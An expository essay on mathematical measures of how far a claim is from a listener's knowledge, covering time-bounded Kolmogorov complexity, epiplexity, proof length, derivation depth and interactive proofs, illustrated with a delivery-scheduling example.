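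Charles Bennett, who helped define the symmetric distance between strings, proposed a measure of time alone in 1988. The logical depth of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print it. The definition allows a program slightly longer than the shortest because a few extra bits can save a great deal of time. A string of ones is shallow, and so is a random string, since its shortest program contains the string and prints it. A table that records which of a thousand difficult depots have a schedule can be deep, because a short program could produce it but might need a long search. Depth is a reasonable measure of the work that a listener avoids by receiving the finished table. But Finzi and colleagues object that it refers to a nearly shortest program whether or not the listener has time to run it.

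### When the order of explanation matters

Let $p$ and $q$ be two random primes of 1,024 bits each, and let $N$ be their product. Anyone who has $p$ and $q$ can get $N$ with one multiplication. A listener with unlimited time can recover $p$ and $q$ from $N$ by trying every possible divisor, so $K$ is small in both directions. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on a classical computer. A listener with limited time needs a hint, and one of the two primes is enough, since dividing $N$ by it gives the other.

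When the listener's computing time is limited, the order in which an explainer presents two facts may greatly change the total number of bits, whereas with unlimited time it makes almost no difference. Stating the primes first takes about 2,000 bits, and their product $N$ then takes almost none. Stating $N$ first also takes about 2,000 bits, but the listener may then need a hint of up to 1,000 more bits to get the primes. If factoring is hard, this hint cannot be very short. There are only about a million 20-bit hints, so if one of them were always enough, a listener could factor quickly by trying them all.

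The general version of this argument uses one-way functions. A function $f$ is one-way if it is easy to compute, but every efficient randomized algorithm, given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes they do. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

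Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas proved that if they do, symmetry of information fails for time-bounded complexity, as *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, proved an equivalence for average cases. They used $rK^t(x)$, the length of the shortest randomized program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps with probability at least 2/3. One-way functions do not exist if and only if the following holds for every source of pairs $(x,y)$ that an efficient program can sample, and for every polynomial $q$. There is a polynomial $p$ such that, for infinitely many lengths $n$ and all $t \ge p(n)$,

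$$rK^t(x \mid y) \le rK^t(x,y) - rK^t(y) + \log t$$

with probability at least $1 - 1/q(n)$. So if one-way functions exist, some efficient source produces pairs for which one order of explanation regularly takes more bits than the joint description.

According to *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004, without any unproven assumption, that symmetry fails for Levin's $Kt$, and a 2026 result extends this to the randomized version. The paper studies programs that may guess. Every run must print either $x$ or a failure symbol, and at least one run must print $x$. For randomized versions of the measure based on such programs, the paper proves that symmetry holds on average for every efficient source, up to small error terms. This suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from the time needed to search,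 since a program that guesses does not spend that time. The paper also gives evidence that symmetry still fails for some pairs when programs may guess. If symmetry held for all pairs, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger classes of problems that most theorists believe to be distinct, would collapse.

These theorems give an explainer a reason to order facts so that the listener can compute each one from the one before it. They do not show that everyday explanations contain anything like a one-way function.

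### The difficulty of finding the shortest explanation

Computing $K^t$ by running every program takes exponential time, and there is strong evidence that no efficient method works for all strings. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that for every polynomial $t(n) \ge (1+\varepsilon)n$ with $\varepsilon > 0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard on average means that for some polynomial $p$, no efficient randomized algorithm computes $K^t$ correctly for more than a fraction $1 - 1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings, so an efficient algorithm could still be right about most strings.

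An explainer needs the conditional version, because the listener already knows something. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Liu and Pass (2021), in *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems*, showed that deciding whether $K^t(x \mid y)$ is below a given number is NP-hard. Shuichi Hirahara showed that even approximating it to within a factor of $n^{1/\mathrm{poly}(\log\log n)}$ is NP-hard. His proof applies only when $t$ is much smaller than the length of $y$, which would correspond to a listener who doesn't have time to go through everything they know.

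Huang, Ilango and Ren (2023), in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Meta-Complexity*, removed that restriction by assuming subexponentially secure witness encryption. They proved that, given $x$ of length $n$ and $y$ of length polynomial in $n$, it is NP-hard to distinguish between these two cases:

- $K^{\mathrm{poly}(n)}(x \mid y) \le n^{0.01}$, so a short explanation exists that the listener can use quickly.
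- $K^{2^{n^2}}(x \mid y) \ge n - O(1)$, so even a listener with $2^{n^2}$ steps needs almost all of $x$ spelled out.

Any positive constant can replace the exponent 0.01. If the exponent were 0.5 and $n$ were a million, the two cases would be 1,000 bits and nearly a million bits.

Witness encryption locks a message with a logical formula. Anyone who has an assignment that satisfies the formula can unlock the message quickly. If no such assignment exists, no feasible computation can learn anything about the message from its locked version. Let $x$ be a random message and $y$ its locked version. If the formula is satisfiable, a short program can produce $x$ from $y$ by using a satisfying assignment stored in the program. Otherwise $y$ doesn't help, and the program has to contain $x$ itself. With the depot's constraints as the formula, $x$ has a short explanation given $y$ exactly when the depot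 has a schedule, so an efficient test for short explanations would solve every scheduling problem.

An AI asked for its shortest explanation therefore cannot be expected to find it in every case, or even to know whether the explanation it gives is a thousand times too long. Even if it knew that a shorter one existed, it might not be able to find it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) distinguishes recognizing that a string has a short program from finding that program. An efficient method for recognizing does not automatically give an efficient method for finding.

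These are worst-case results, though, and a dispatcher's knowledge is not encrypted. The hardness also applies only to an explainer who starts with just $x$ and $y$. In the encryption example, anyone who has the satisfying assignment can write the short explanation immediately. Similarly, a scheduler that has just done the search may have kept the key step.

Hirahara and Nanashima describe it as unresolved whether approximating $K^t$ without side information is NP-hard. Hirahara had shown in 2018 that worst-case hardness would imply average-case hardness. *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2026) summarizes this result for the task of telling whether $K^t(x)$ is at most $s_1$ or $K^{p(t)}(x)$ is above $s_2$. If no efficient randomized algorithm can do this for any polynomial $p$, and a further assumption about removing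 randomness from algorithms holds, then the task is also hard on average for algorithms that may give up but never give a wrong answer.

None of these theorems assumes the exponential time hypothesis. Its refutation removed the support for every lower bound that did, as Szeider points out. The assumption behind the result of Huang and colleagues sounds similar but survives. "Subexponentially secure" usually means that an attack takes at least $2^{n^\delta}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm as

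$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. For every $\delta < 1$, this exponent eventually exceeds $n^\delta$, so the algorithm is too slow to contradict the assumption. A proof that P equals NP would be a different matter. There would be no one-way functions, and *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, notes that one could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

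### Epiplexity

All the measures so far count every missing bit alike, including bits that no one would call insight. A depot's records for a year contain regularities, such as which vans fit which bays, and accidents, such as which customer happened to order on 3 May. Finzi and colleagues separate the two with a two-part code, which first describes a model and then describes the data with the help of the model. They require the model to be a program $P$ that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within a time limit $T$. For random data $X$, the best model is

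$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with time $T$ can use. The second part, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy differs from time-bounded complexity, $K^t$. It is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long output that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. Suppose it turns 256 bits into a million. The output's $K^t$ is at most 256 plus a constant, since a program can contain the seed and run the generator. But Finzi and colleagues proved that for polynomial-time observers without the seed, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million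 bits and its epiplexity is close to a constant.

They also proved a version of the order effect. If $f$ is a one-way permutation (a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output), $X$ is uniformly random and $Y = f(X)$, then predicting $Y$ first and $X$ second leaves more time-bounded entropy than the reverse order, by more than any constant multiple of $\log n$. Their lower bound on epiplexity is much weaker. Assuming one-way functions exist, they showed that some sources have epiplexity of at least order $\log n$, which is on the order of 20 bits for a million bits of data.

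Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity for real data by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, where the loss is the number of bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data. A network that keeps improving for a long time has learned a lot from the data. The method derives the network's description length by subtraction. This relies on symmetry of information, which they acknowledge fails under time limits. Their more rigorous method encodes a student network's training on text generated by a teacher network, and is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

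The first experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change according to a rule based on their neighbours. A network had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, gave little entropy and little epiplexity. Rule 30 gave maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 gave a moderate amount of entropy and a lot of epiplexity, and the network kept improving with more computing power. All three rules are equally short, so $K$ is nearly the same for each.

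Another experiment resembles the exchange between hints and effort. The network had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, with the first $h$ cells of the starting row hidden. Its loss settled at $h$ bits, the best possible value, but the computing power it needed to reach it grew exponentially with $h$. One would expect this growth if the network tried all $2^h$ possible starting rows and eliminated those that conflicted with the cells it had seen so far.

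More computing power can also reduce the structure a listener needs, because a listener who can simulate a process doesn't need the concepts that help a slower one. With rule 54, a network with limited compute had to learn which patterns move across the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, a network that worked through the intermediate rows one by one did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

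The order effect appeared in chess games from Lichess. When the moves came before the final position, the network could find the position simply by applying the moves. When the position came first, the network had to infer how the game might have reached it, and both entropy and epiplexity were higher, except at small computing budgets. After further training, the network that saw positions first did equally well on chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side had the advantage. So the network learned more about chess from the order that was harder to predict.

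Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess and small images at a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. They found the most epiplexity in the text and the least in the images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail.

Epiplexity is a better account of what can be taught than $K^t$ in two ways. It leaves out accidental detail, and it changes with the observer's computing power in a way that the automata experiments support. But it describes what an observer can learn from data alone, and a teacher can often do better. In the pseudorandom generator example, the data have almost no epiplexity, but a message containing the 256-bit seed lets the observer predict a million apparently random bits. $K^t(x \mid y)$ counts that message, so it remains the better measure when someone who has already done the work explains a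 single claim.

More epiplexity is also not always better. A short program can express the fact that eleven deliveries do not fit into ten slots, so this fact adds little to the epiplexity of the depot's records, but it is what the dispatcher needs. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task. Their definitions allow the observer to start with an existing model, which would bring epiplexity closer to a distance between a particular listener and a body of knowledge. They did not measure this version, but they suggest using it to find which additional data would most help a network that has already been trained.

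## Theorems on the length of proofs in a shared formal system

Some listeners have time to check an argument but not to find it. Such a listener lacks the argument itself, so another measure of inferential distance is the length of the shortest proof from the listener's premise base.

### Symbols, steps and the choice of system

In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlak (1998) requires only that a machine be able to check a proof system's proofs in polynomial time. The length of a proof in symbols is the number of characters needed to write it in a fixed alphabet. Its length in steps is the number of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof can have few steps and still be too long to read, because a single line may contain an enormous formula.

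If a statement has a proof, a search through all texts in order of length will find the shortest one, so its length in symbols is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. Finding the minimum number of steps is harder, because infinitely many proofs can have the same number of steps. The logician Samuel Buss showed that for one standard system, no algorithm can decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most $n$ steps.

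Proof length also depends on the formal system. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes a trick due to William Craig for constructing a system in which every theorem has a proof of a few steps. For each theorem $A$, the system has the axiom "$A$, and $k = k$", where $k$ is a number that encodes an ordinary proof of $A$. A machine can recognize these axioms by decoding $k$, and $A$ follows from its axiom almost immediately. The trick doesn't reduce the number of symbols, because the numeral for $k$ is at least as long as the ordinary proof. Rohit Parikh, who studied step counts in the 1970s, excluded such systems by allowing only a finite list of rule patterns.

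Proof lengths can also differ greatly between natural systems. Daoud and Pakhomov, in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, compare two natural sets of axioms for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Both sets prove the same theorems, but some theorems with proofs of length $x$ from one set need proofs of length around $2^{2^{x^\varepsilon}}$ from the other, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. A proof length therefore means little as a distance unless one also names the system. Conditional complexity doesn't have this problem, because changing the universal machine changes it by at most a constant.

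### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936, Kurt Gödel published a short paper on how much moving from one order of arithmetic to the next can shorten proofs. First-order arithmetic has variables only for numbers, second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, and so on. Gödel stated that for any computable function $f$, some theorem provable in both systems has a proof of $k$ steps in the higher-order system but no proof of $f(k)$ or fewer steps in the lower-order one.

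Buss (2021) recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel never gave a proof of his theorem on the length of proofs. Andrzej Mostowski proved the version that measures length in symbols in 1952. Parikh proved a version that counts steps in 1973, for arithmetic with a restricted vocabulary, and Buss extended it to the usual vocabulary in 1994.

A sentence that refers to itself shows how the speed-up works. Let $T$ be the shared system and $N$ a huge number with a short definition, such as $10^{100}$. Using Gödel's methods, one can write a sentence $\varphi$ that amounts to "$\varphi$ has no proof in $T$ of $N$ or fewer symbols". Suppose $\varphi$ had such a proof. Then $\varphi$ would be false, and checking the proof inside $T$ would give a proof of "not $\varphi$", so $T$ would be inconsistent. If $T$ is consistent, $\varphi$ is therefore true and any proof of it in $T$ has more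 than $N$ symbols. $T$ does prove $\varphi$, because one can list every text of up to $N$ symbols and check inside $T$ that none of them proves $\varphi$. But a listener who accepts the extra axiom "$T$ is consistent" needs only the argument in this paragraph, which is equally short for every $N$ with a short definition.

Let $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in $T$ has $n$ or fewer symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlak showed that its shortest proof in $T$ has at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Pudlak later raised this lower bound to the order of $n/(\log n)^2$ for a slightly extended logic, and also found proofs whose length is polynomial in $n$. For $n = 10^{100}$, the improved bound is about $10^{95}$ symbols, up to a constant factor. With "$T$ is consistent" as an axiom, one only has to substitute $n$ into it,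 so the proof is about as long as $n$ written in binary, which is 333 digits, up to a constant factor.

These sentences are about proofs, but ordinary mathematics has similar examples. Friedman (1998), in *length of proofs*, gives one about trees, which are branching diagrams like organization charts. It concerns lists in which the $i$-th tree has at most $i$ nodes and each node carries one of six labels. One tree fits inside another if its nodes can be matched to some of the other's nodes so that labels and closest common ancestors stay the same. The theorem is that for some length $n$, every such list of $n$ trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one. This is a finite form of a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. It has a short proof in a system called $\mathrm{ID}_2$, but any proof in the weaker $\mathrm{ID}_1$ has at least as many symbols as a tower of 1,000 twos, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$.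 The theorem can be proved in $\mathrm{ID}_1$ by giving a suitable $n$ and checking every list, but that $n$ is even larger than the tower. Friedman remarks that allowing abbreviations might reduce the height of the tower to 998 or so.

Proofs can also shrink when the listener gains vocabulary but no new facts about the original subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes to the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel theory and has the same theorems about sets. Yet Pudlak showed that, for some of these theorems, adding classes reduces the length of the shortest proof from a tower of exponentials in $n$ to a polynomial in $n$.

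These theorems show that enormous distances exist, but they don't help much to decide whether a particular claim is far away. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that lower bounds were available only for artificial statements or for very weak systems. The known proofs of the four colour theorem are long, for example, but nobody could show that it has no short proof in ordinary set theory.

### Trusting the explainer's system

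A soundness axiom, "every statement that the explainer's system proves is true", is short. A dispatcher who accepts it for the scheduler's system can accept a verdict without further explanation once they know that the system can prove it, however long the proof from the dispatcher's own premises is.

Establishing that a proof exists can be much easier than writing it out. For statements like $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$, Pudlak shows that $T$ can prove in about $\log n$ symbols that the statement has a proof in $T$. If $T$ is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, a search through all texts of up to $n$ symbols would prove the statement. The listener still needs the step from "this has a proof" to "this is true", which $T$ does not prove in general. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot even prove its own consistency. Trust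 in the system therefore has to rest on something else, such as testing or inspecting it.

Shorter proofs are no evidence that a new axiom is true. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that, for every computable function $f$, adding any statement $A$ that $T$ does not prove, true or false, shortens some proofs by more than $f$. Suppose this failed for some $f$. For any statement $B$, "$A$ or $B$" has a short proof from $A$, so if it also had a proof in $T$, one could find it by checking all texts up to a length given by $f$. But "$A$ or $B$" has a proof in $T$ exactly when $B$ follows from $T$ and "not $A$". The search would therefore decide what follows from $T$ and "not $A$", which no algorithm can do for a consistent system with basic arithmetic.

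A listener who only looks for contradictions can miss a false axiom. If $T$ is consistent, then so is $T$ with the false axiom "$T$ is inconsistent". Parikh also constructed inconsistent systems whose shortest contradiction is too long for anyone to write. One of them adds a notion of "feasible number" to arithmetic. Zero is feasible, and if $x$ is feasible then so is $x+1$, but a certain gigantic number is not. According to Buss, Parikh showed that any statement of ordinary arithmetic with a short enough proof in this system also has a proof without the new notion.

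Suppose the scheduler still uses a rule that vans must stay idle for an hour between trips, although the depot abolished it last month. The scheduler's system is consistent and its proofs are valid, but its verdict that "no schedule exists" may be wrong. A proof from the dispatcher's own premises would have to state the rule, so the dispatcher could object to it. A dispatcher who has accepted the soundness axiom doesn't get that chance, because the proof no longer has to state the rule.

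### What lemmas are worth

A lemma is an intermediate result that a proof establishes once and then uses. In formal logic, the cut rule allows this by combining a proof of $A$ with a derivation of $B$ from $A$ into a proof of $B$. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that every theorem of first-order logic has a cut-free proof, which is one that doesn't use this rule. Every formula in a cut-free proof is a part of the theorem, except that the names of objects in the formula may differ.

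Removing lemmas can make proofs much longer. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever $x$ has it, so does $x+1$. A direct proof that 65,536 has the property uses the second premise 65,536 times. It needs every step, because without the one from $i$ to $i+1$, the other premises it uses could all be true even if the property stopped at $i$.

A lemma makes this proof much shorter. A number $x$ is a safe jump if adding $x$ to any number with the property gives another number with the property. The number 1 is a safe jump, and if $x$ is a safe jump then so is $2x$, because one can jump by $x$ twice. Sixteen doublings from 1 therefore show that 65,536 is a safe jump. A second lemma, about safe exponents, shortens the proof further. A number $k$ is a safe exponent if multiplying any safe jump by $2^k$ gives a safe jump. The number 1 is a safe exponent, and if $k$ is a safe exponent then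 so is $2k$. Four doublings from 1 show that 16 is a safe exponent, so $2^{16}$, which is 65,536, is a safe jump.

Each extra layer of lemmas replaces the number of repetitions by roughly its logarithm. Pudlak uses this idea to construct a sequence of statements whose proofs grow only polynomially with $n$, while their cut-free proofs have at least as many lines as a tower of exponentials of height $n$. A cut-free proof needs at least 65,536 lines for $n = 5$, and for $n = 6$ the minimum number of lines has 19,729 digits. The height of the tower depends on how complicated the lemmas are. In propositional logic, which has no "for all" or "there exists", removing lemmas lengthens proofs at most exponentially.

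Under conditional description length, knowing $y$ shortens the description of $x$ by at most about $K(y)$ bits, so a piece of knowledge never shortens the description of one claim by more than about its own length. A lemma that follows easily from what the listener already accepts adds almost no information by this measure, yet it can shorten the proof of a single claim by far more than its own length. This helps explain why teachers prove lemmas first even when they have only one theorem to teach.

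### Proofs that no schedule exists

The scheduler's verdict can be stated in propositional logic, because it concerns a finite set of yes-or-no variables. A tautology is a formula that is true for every assignment of its variables. In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as any polynomial-time test that accepts at least one text as a proof of each tautology and accepts none for any other formula. A set of constraints is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so these systems can also prove that no schedule exists. Such a proof is called a refutation of the constraints.

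Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP equals coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that is easy to check. For example, a schedule that meets all the requirements is evidence that such a schedule exists. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such evidence. Whether the two classes are equal is still unknown. If they differ, then P and NP also differ, and in every proof system an explainer and a listener could share, some impossible scheduling problems have no polynomial-length proof that they are impossible.

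Theorists know more about particular systems. Resolution, the most important system for automated theorem proving, works with clauses, which are lists of alternatives. Its only rule is that "$C$ or $D$" follows from "$C$ or $p$" and "$D$ or not $p$". A refutation starts from the constraints and ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so is false.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove the pigeonhole principle, which states that $n+1$ objects do not fit into $n$ places with one object in each. Any $n$ of the objects do fit, so clauses about only a few objects are not enough to derive a contradiction. Pudlák proves the bound by a method of Miklós Ajtai's, which assigns some of the objects to places at random. If a refutation were short, some such assignment would simplify all its long clauses. The remaining clauses would then involve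 too few objects and places to produce the empty clause.

One systematic resolution refutation for the depot proves, for each $i$ from 1 to 11 in turn and every set of $i-1$ slots, that the first $i$ deliveries do not all fit into that set. With $n$ slots, this takes $n(n+3)2^{n-2}$ steps, which is 33,280 for ten slots. A shorter refutation may exist for ten slots, but by Haken's theorem the length of even the shortest refutation grows exponentially with $n$.

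The cutting planes system replaces clauses with inequalities between whole numbers. Each variable is 1 if a given delivery goes into a given slot and 0 if not. For three deliveries $x$, $y$ and $z$ competing for one slot, the constraints are $x+y \le 1$, $y+z \le 1$ and $x+z \le 1$. Adding them gives $2x+2y+2z \le 3$, and dividing by 2 and rounding down gives $x+y+z \le 1$. Continuing in this way, it takes 71 lines to prove that a slot holds at most one of the eleven deliveries, so ten slots take 710 lines. Another 20 additions combine these results with the requirement that every delivery has a slot, giving the contradiction $11 \le 10$.

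A dispatcher whose premise base includes the pigeonhole principle needs only one step, which is to apply it to eleven deliveries and ten slots.

| System | Steps for 10 slots | Steps for 100 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, systematic refutation | 33,280 | about $3 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Cutting planes | 730 | 524,800 |
| Pigeonhole principle as a premise | 1 | 1 |

A certificate that suits the scheduler's software may therefore be a terrible explanation for a person, even though both concern the same constraints. A refutation that a program checks in a second may have no equivalent that a person could read.

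Frege systems are the usual textbook systems for propositional logic, with rules such as "from $A$ and 'if $A$ then $B$', infer $B$". They have polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Cook and Reckhow showed that any Frege system can simulate any other with at most a polynomial increase in proof length, so the choice of rules matters little here.

Pudlak describes a game that turns a Frege proof into a conversation. A prover asks a sceptic, who denies the claim, whether various formulas are true. The game ends when the answers plainly conflict, for example when the sceptic accepts $A$ and $B$ separately but rejects "$A$ and $B$". The prover can use binary search to find the first line of the proof that the sceptic rejects, starting by asking whether all the lines in the first half are true. The number of questions needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps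 in the shortest proof, so a million steps require about 20 questions times a constant. But a single question can be as long as half the proof, and a sceptic who reaches a contradiction may still not see why the claim is true.

### What faster 3-SAT algorithms change

The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 also give an upper bound on the length of proofs that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a set of clauses with three alternatives each. The algorithms are deterministic and count the satisfying assignments, so when the count is zero, a complete log of the computation is a refutation that a machine can check step by step. If we accept such logs as proofs, every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables has a refutation of length $2^{o(n)}$. The listener also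 has to accept that the algorithm is correct, which the machine-checked proofs establish once for all inputs.

This does not show that resolution, cutting planes or Frege systems have refutations that short. Someone would first have to translate both the log and the proof of correctness into the rules of those systems. Haken's theorem assumes no unproven hypothesis, so it still holds. It is also consistent with the new running time, because the pigeonhole formula for $n$ slots has $n(n+1)$ variables, so a length exponential in $n$ is exponential only in roughly the square root of the number of variables.

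The saving does not extend to every kind of impossibility. Computational Complexity points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of stops, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The claim that no route reaches every customer before closing time is one such impossibility. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any input a computer could store, so its log for a real depot would be no better than a list of failed assignments.

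### Derivation depth

In *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026) relate the number of steps in a derivation to the number of bits in its conclusion. They start from a premise base $B$ and assume that every other statement has one standard final inference, which derives it from a set of immediate premises. Statements in $B$ have derivation depth 0, and every other statement has a depth one greater than that of its deepest immediate premise.

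Suppose the dispatcher knows that van 3 is under repair and that only van 3 carries frozen goods. The conclusion that no working van carries frozen goods has depth 1, and the further conclusion that today's frozen order has to wait has depth 2.

To describe a derivation, one names the rule and the earlier lines that each step uses. If $B$ has $m$ premises and the derivation has $d$ steps, there are at most $m+d$ lines to choose from, so each name takes about $\log_2(m+d)$ bits. The description is enough to reconstruct the conclusion $q$. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for typical conclusions and under further assumptions, no much shorter description exists, so

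$$K(q \mid B) = \Theta\bigl(d \log_2(m+d)\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ means equality up to a constant factor. With 1,000 premises and 50 steps, $50 \log_2 1050$ is about 500 bits.

An example from the paper fits this figure well. Each conclusion has the form "fact 17 and fact 402 and ..." and joins 51 of the 1,000 premises, which takes 50 steps. There are about $2^{506}$ ordered lists of 51 different premises, so most such conclusions need around 506 bits.

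The result depends on several assumptions:

- The premise base is finite, and the standard inferences are computable and always lead back to the premises.
- The depth and the number of steps in the shortest derivation differ by at most a constant factor. Joining 1,024 facts in pairs breaks this assumption, because it takes 1,023 steps but has a depth of only 10.
- The depth is at least $\log m$ and at most polynomial in $m$.
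- At each number of steps, there are enough different conclusions to fill most of the available descriptions.
- The conclusion in question is not unusually easy to describe.

Qiu and colleagues show what happens without the last two assumptions. If each statement in a chain implies the next, the millionth has depth one million, but its position takes only about 20 bits to specify. Similarly, the scheduler's verdict takes only a few bits, however long its proof is. For such claims, the result guarantees only that $K(q \mid B)$ is at most a constant times $d\log_2(m+d)$, which gives almost no information about how large $d$ is. The two-way link thus holds when the conclusion carries a lot of information, but fails for short claims with long proofs, where inferential distance is most troublesome.

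Qiu and colleagues say that derivation depth need not match proof length, running time or algorithmic information in general. They leave open which real logics and workloads satisfy their assumptions. Their method for separating basic premises from stored conclusions needs an algorithm that decides whether one statement follows from others. Such algorithms exist for propositional logic and some database languages, but not for first-order logic in general.

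The measure was designed to help decide which conclusions a database should store, and a teacher faces a similar decision. Storing a typical conclusion that takes $d$ steps to derive from $m$ premises requires about $d\log_2(m+d)$ bits and saves $d$ steps each time someone needs it. If storing one bit takes $\rho$ times the resources of carrying out one step, storage saves resources overall after about $\rho\log_2(m+d)$ uses. For 1,000 premises, 50 steps and $\rho = 1$, that is about ten uses, up to a constant factor. The pigeonhole principle is short to state and long to derive, so storing it saves many more steps per bit than storing a typical conclusion, and a dispatcher might do well to learn it even for a single use.

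## Theorems on what one untrusted prover can convince a verifier of

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasts proofs "written down in a book", whose writer has to answer every possible question in advance, with proofs "explained in class", where listeners can interrupt. It models the classroom kind as an interactive proof, which is the remaining candidate for a measure of inferential distance.

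### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier start with the same statement. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has to finish in polynomial time, but can toss coins that the prover doesn't see. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, set two conditions, which must hold for every power $k$ and all sufficiently large statement lengths $n$:

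- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least $1 - n^{-k}$.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than $n^{-k}$.

The exact thresholds hardly matter, and probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 would do, because the verifier can repeat the conversation and take a majority vote. The verifier has to trust its own coin flips, but it doesn't need to trust the prover or know how the prover works.

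If the verifier tossed no coins, its questions would add nothing, because the prover could predict them all and write out the whole conversation beforehand as an ordinary written proof.

Suppose the scheduler has two road maps with the place names removed and claims that they show different networks. If they showed the same network, it could prove this by listing which junction matches which. Nobody knows a short written proof of difference that works for every pair of maps. But there is an interactive proof, which *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses as an illustration. The verifier secretly picks one of the maps at random, shuffles its junctions, and asks the prover which map it was. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled map could equally have come from either, and the prover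 can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so a verifier who hears 20 right answers has good reason to believe that the networks differ, without having seen a difference between them.

### The sumcheck protocol

The scheduler's verdict that no schedule exists means that the number of valid schedules is zero. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented around 1990, can prove claims about counts like this one.

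Take a tiny depot with one delivery, which can go out in the morning ($x$) or in the afternoon ($y$), and suppose both slots are shut. The constraints are "$x$ or $y$", "not $x$" and "not $y$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x+y-xy$, "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "and" becomes multiplication:

$$g(x,y) = (x+y-xy)(1-x)(1-y).$$

This polynomial equals 1 for a valid schedule and 0 for any other, so the number of valid schedules is the sum of $g$ over the four combinations of 0 and 1. The prover claims that the sum is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count, and $-6$ is the same as 95. The modulus has to be a prime, and it has to be larger than the number of possible schedules because otherwise a depot with exactly 101 valid schedules would appear to have none.

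1. The prover sends $g_1(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x(1-x)$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 0$, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value, $x = 3$, and computes $g_1(3) = -6$. The prover now has to show that $g(3,0) + g(3,1) = -6$.
3. The prover sends $g_2(y) = g(3,y) = (3-2y)(-2)(1-y)$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = -6$.
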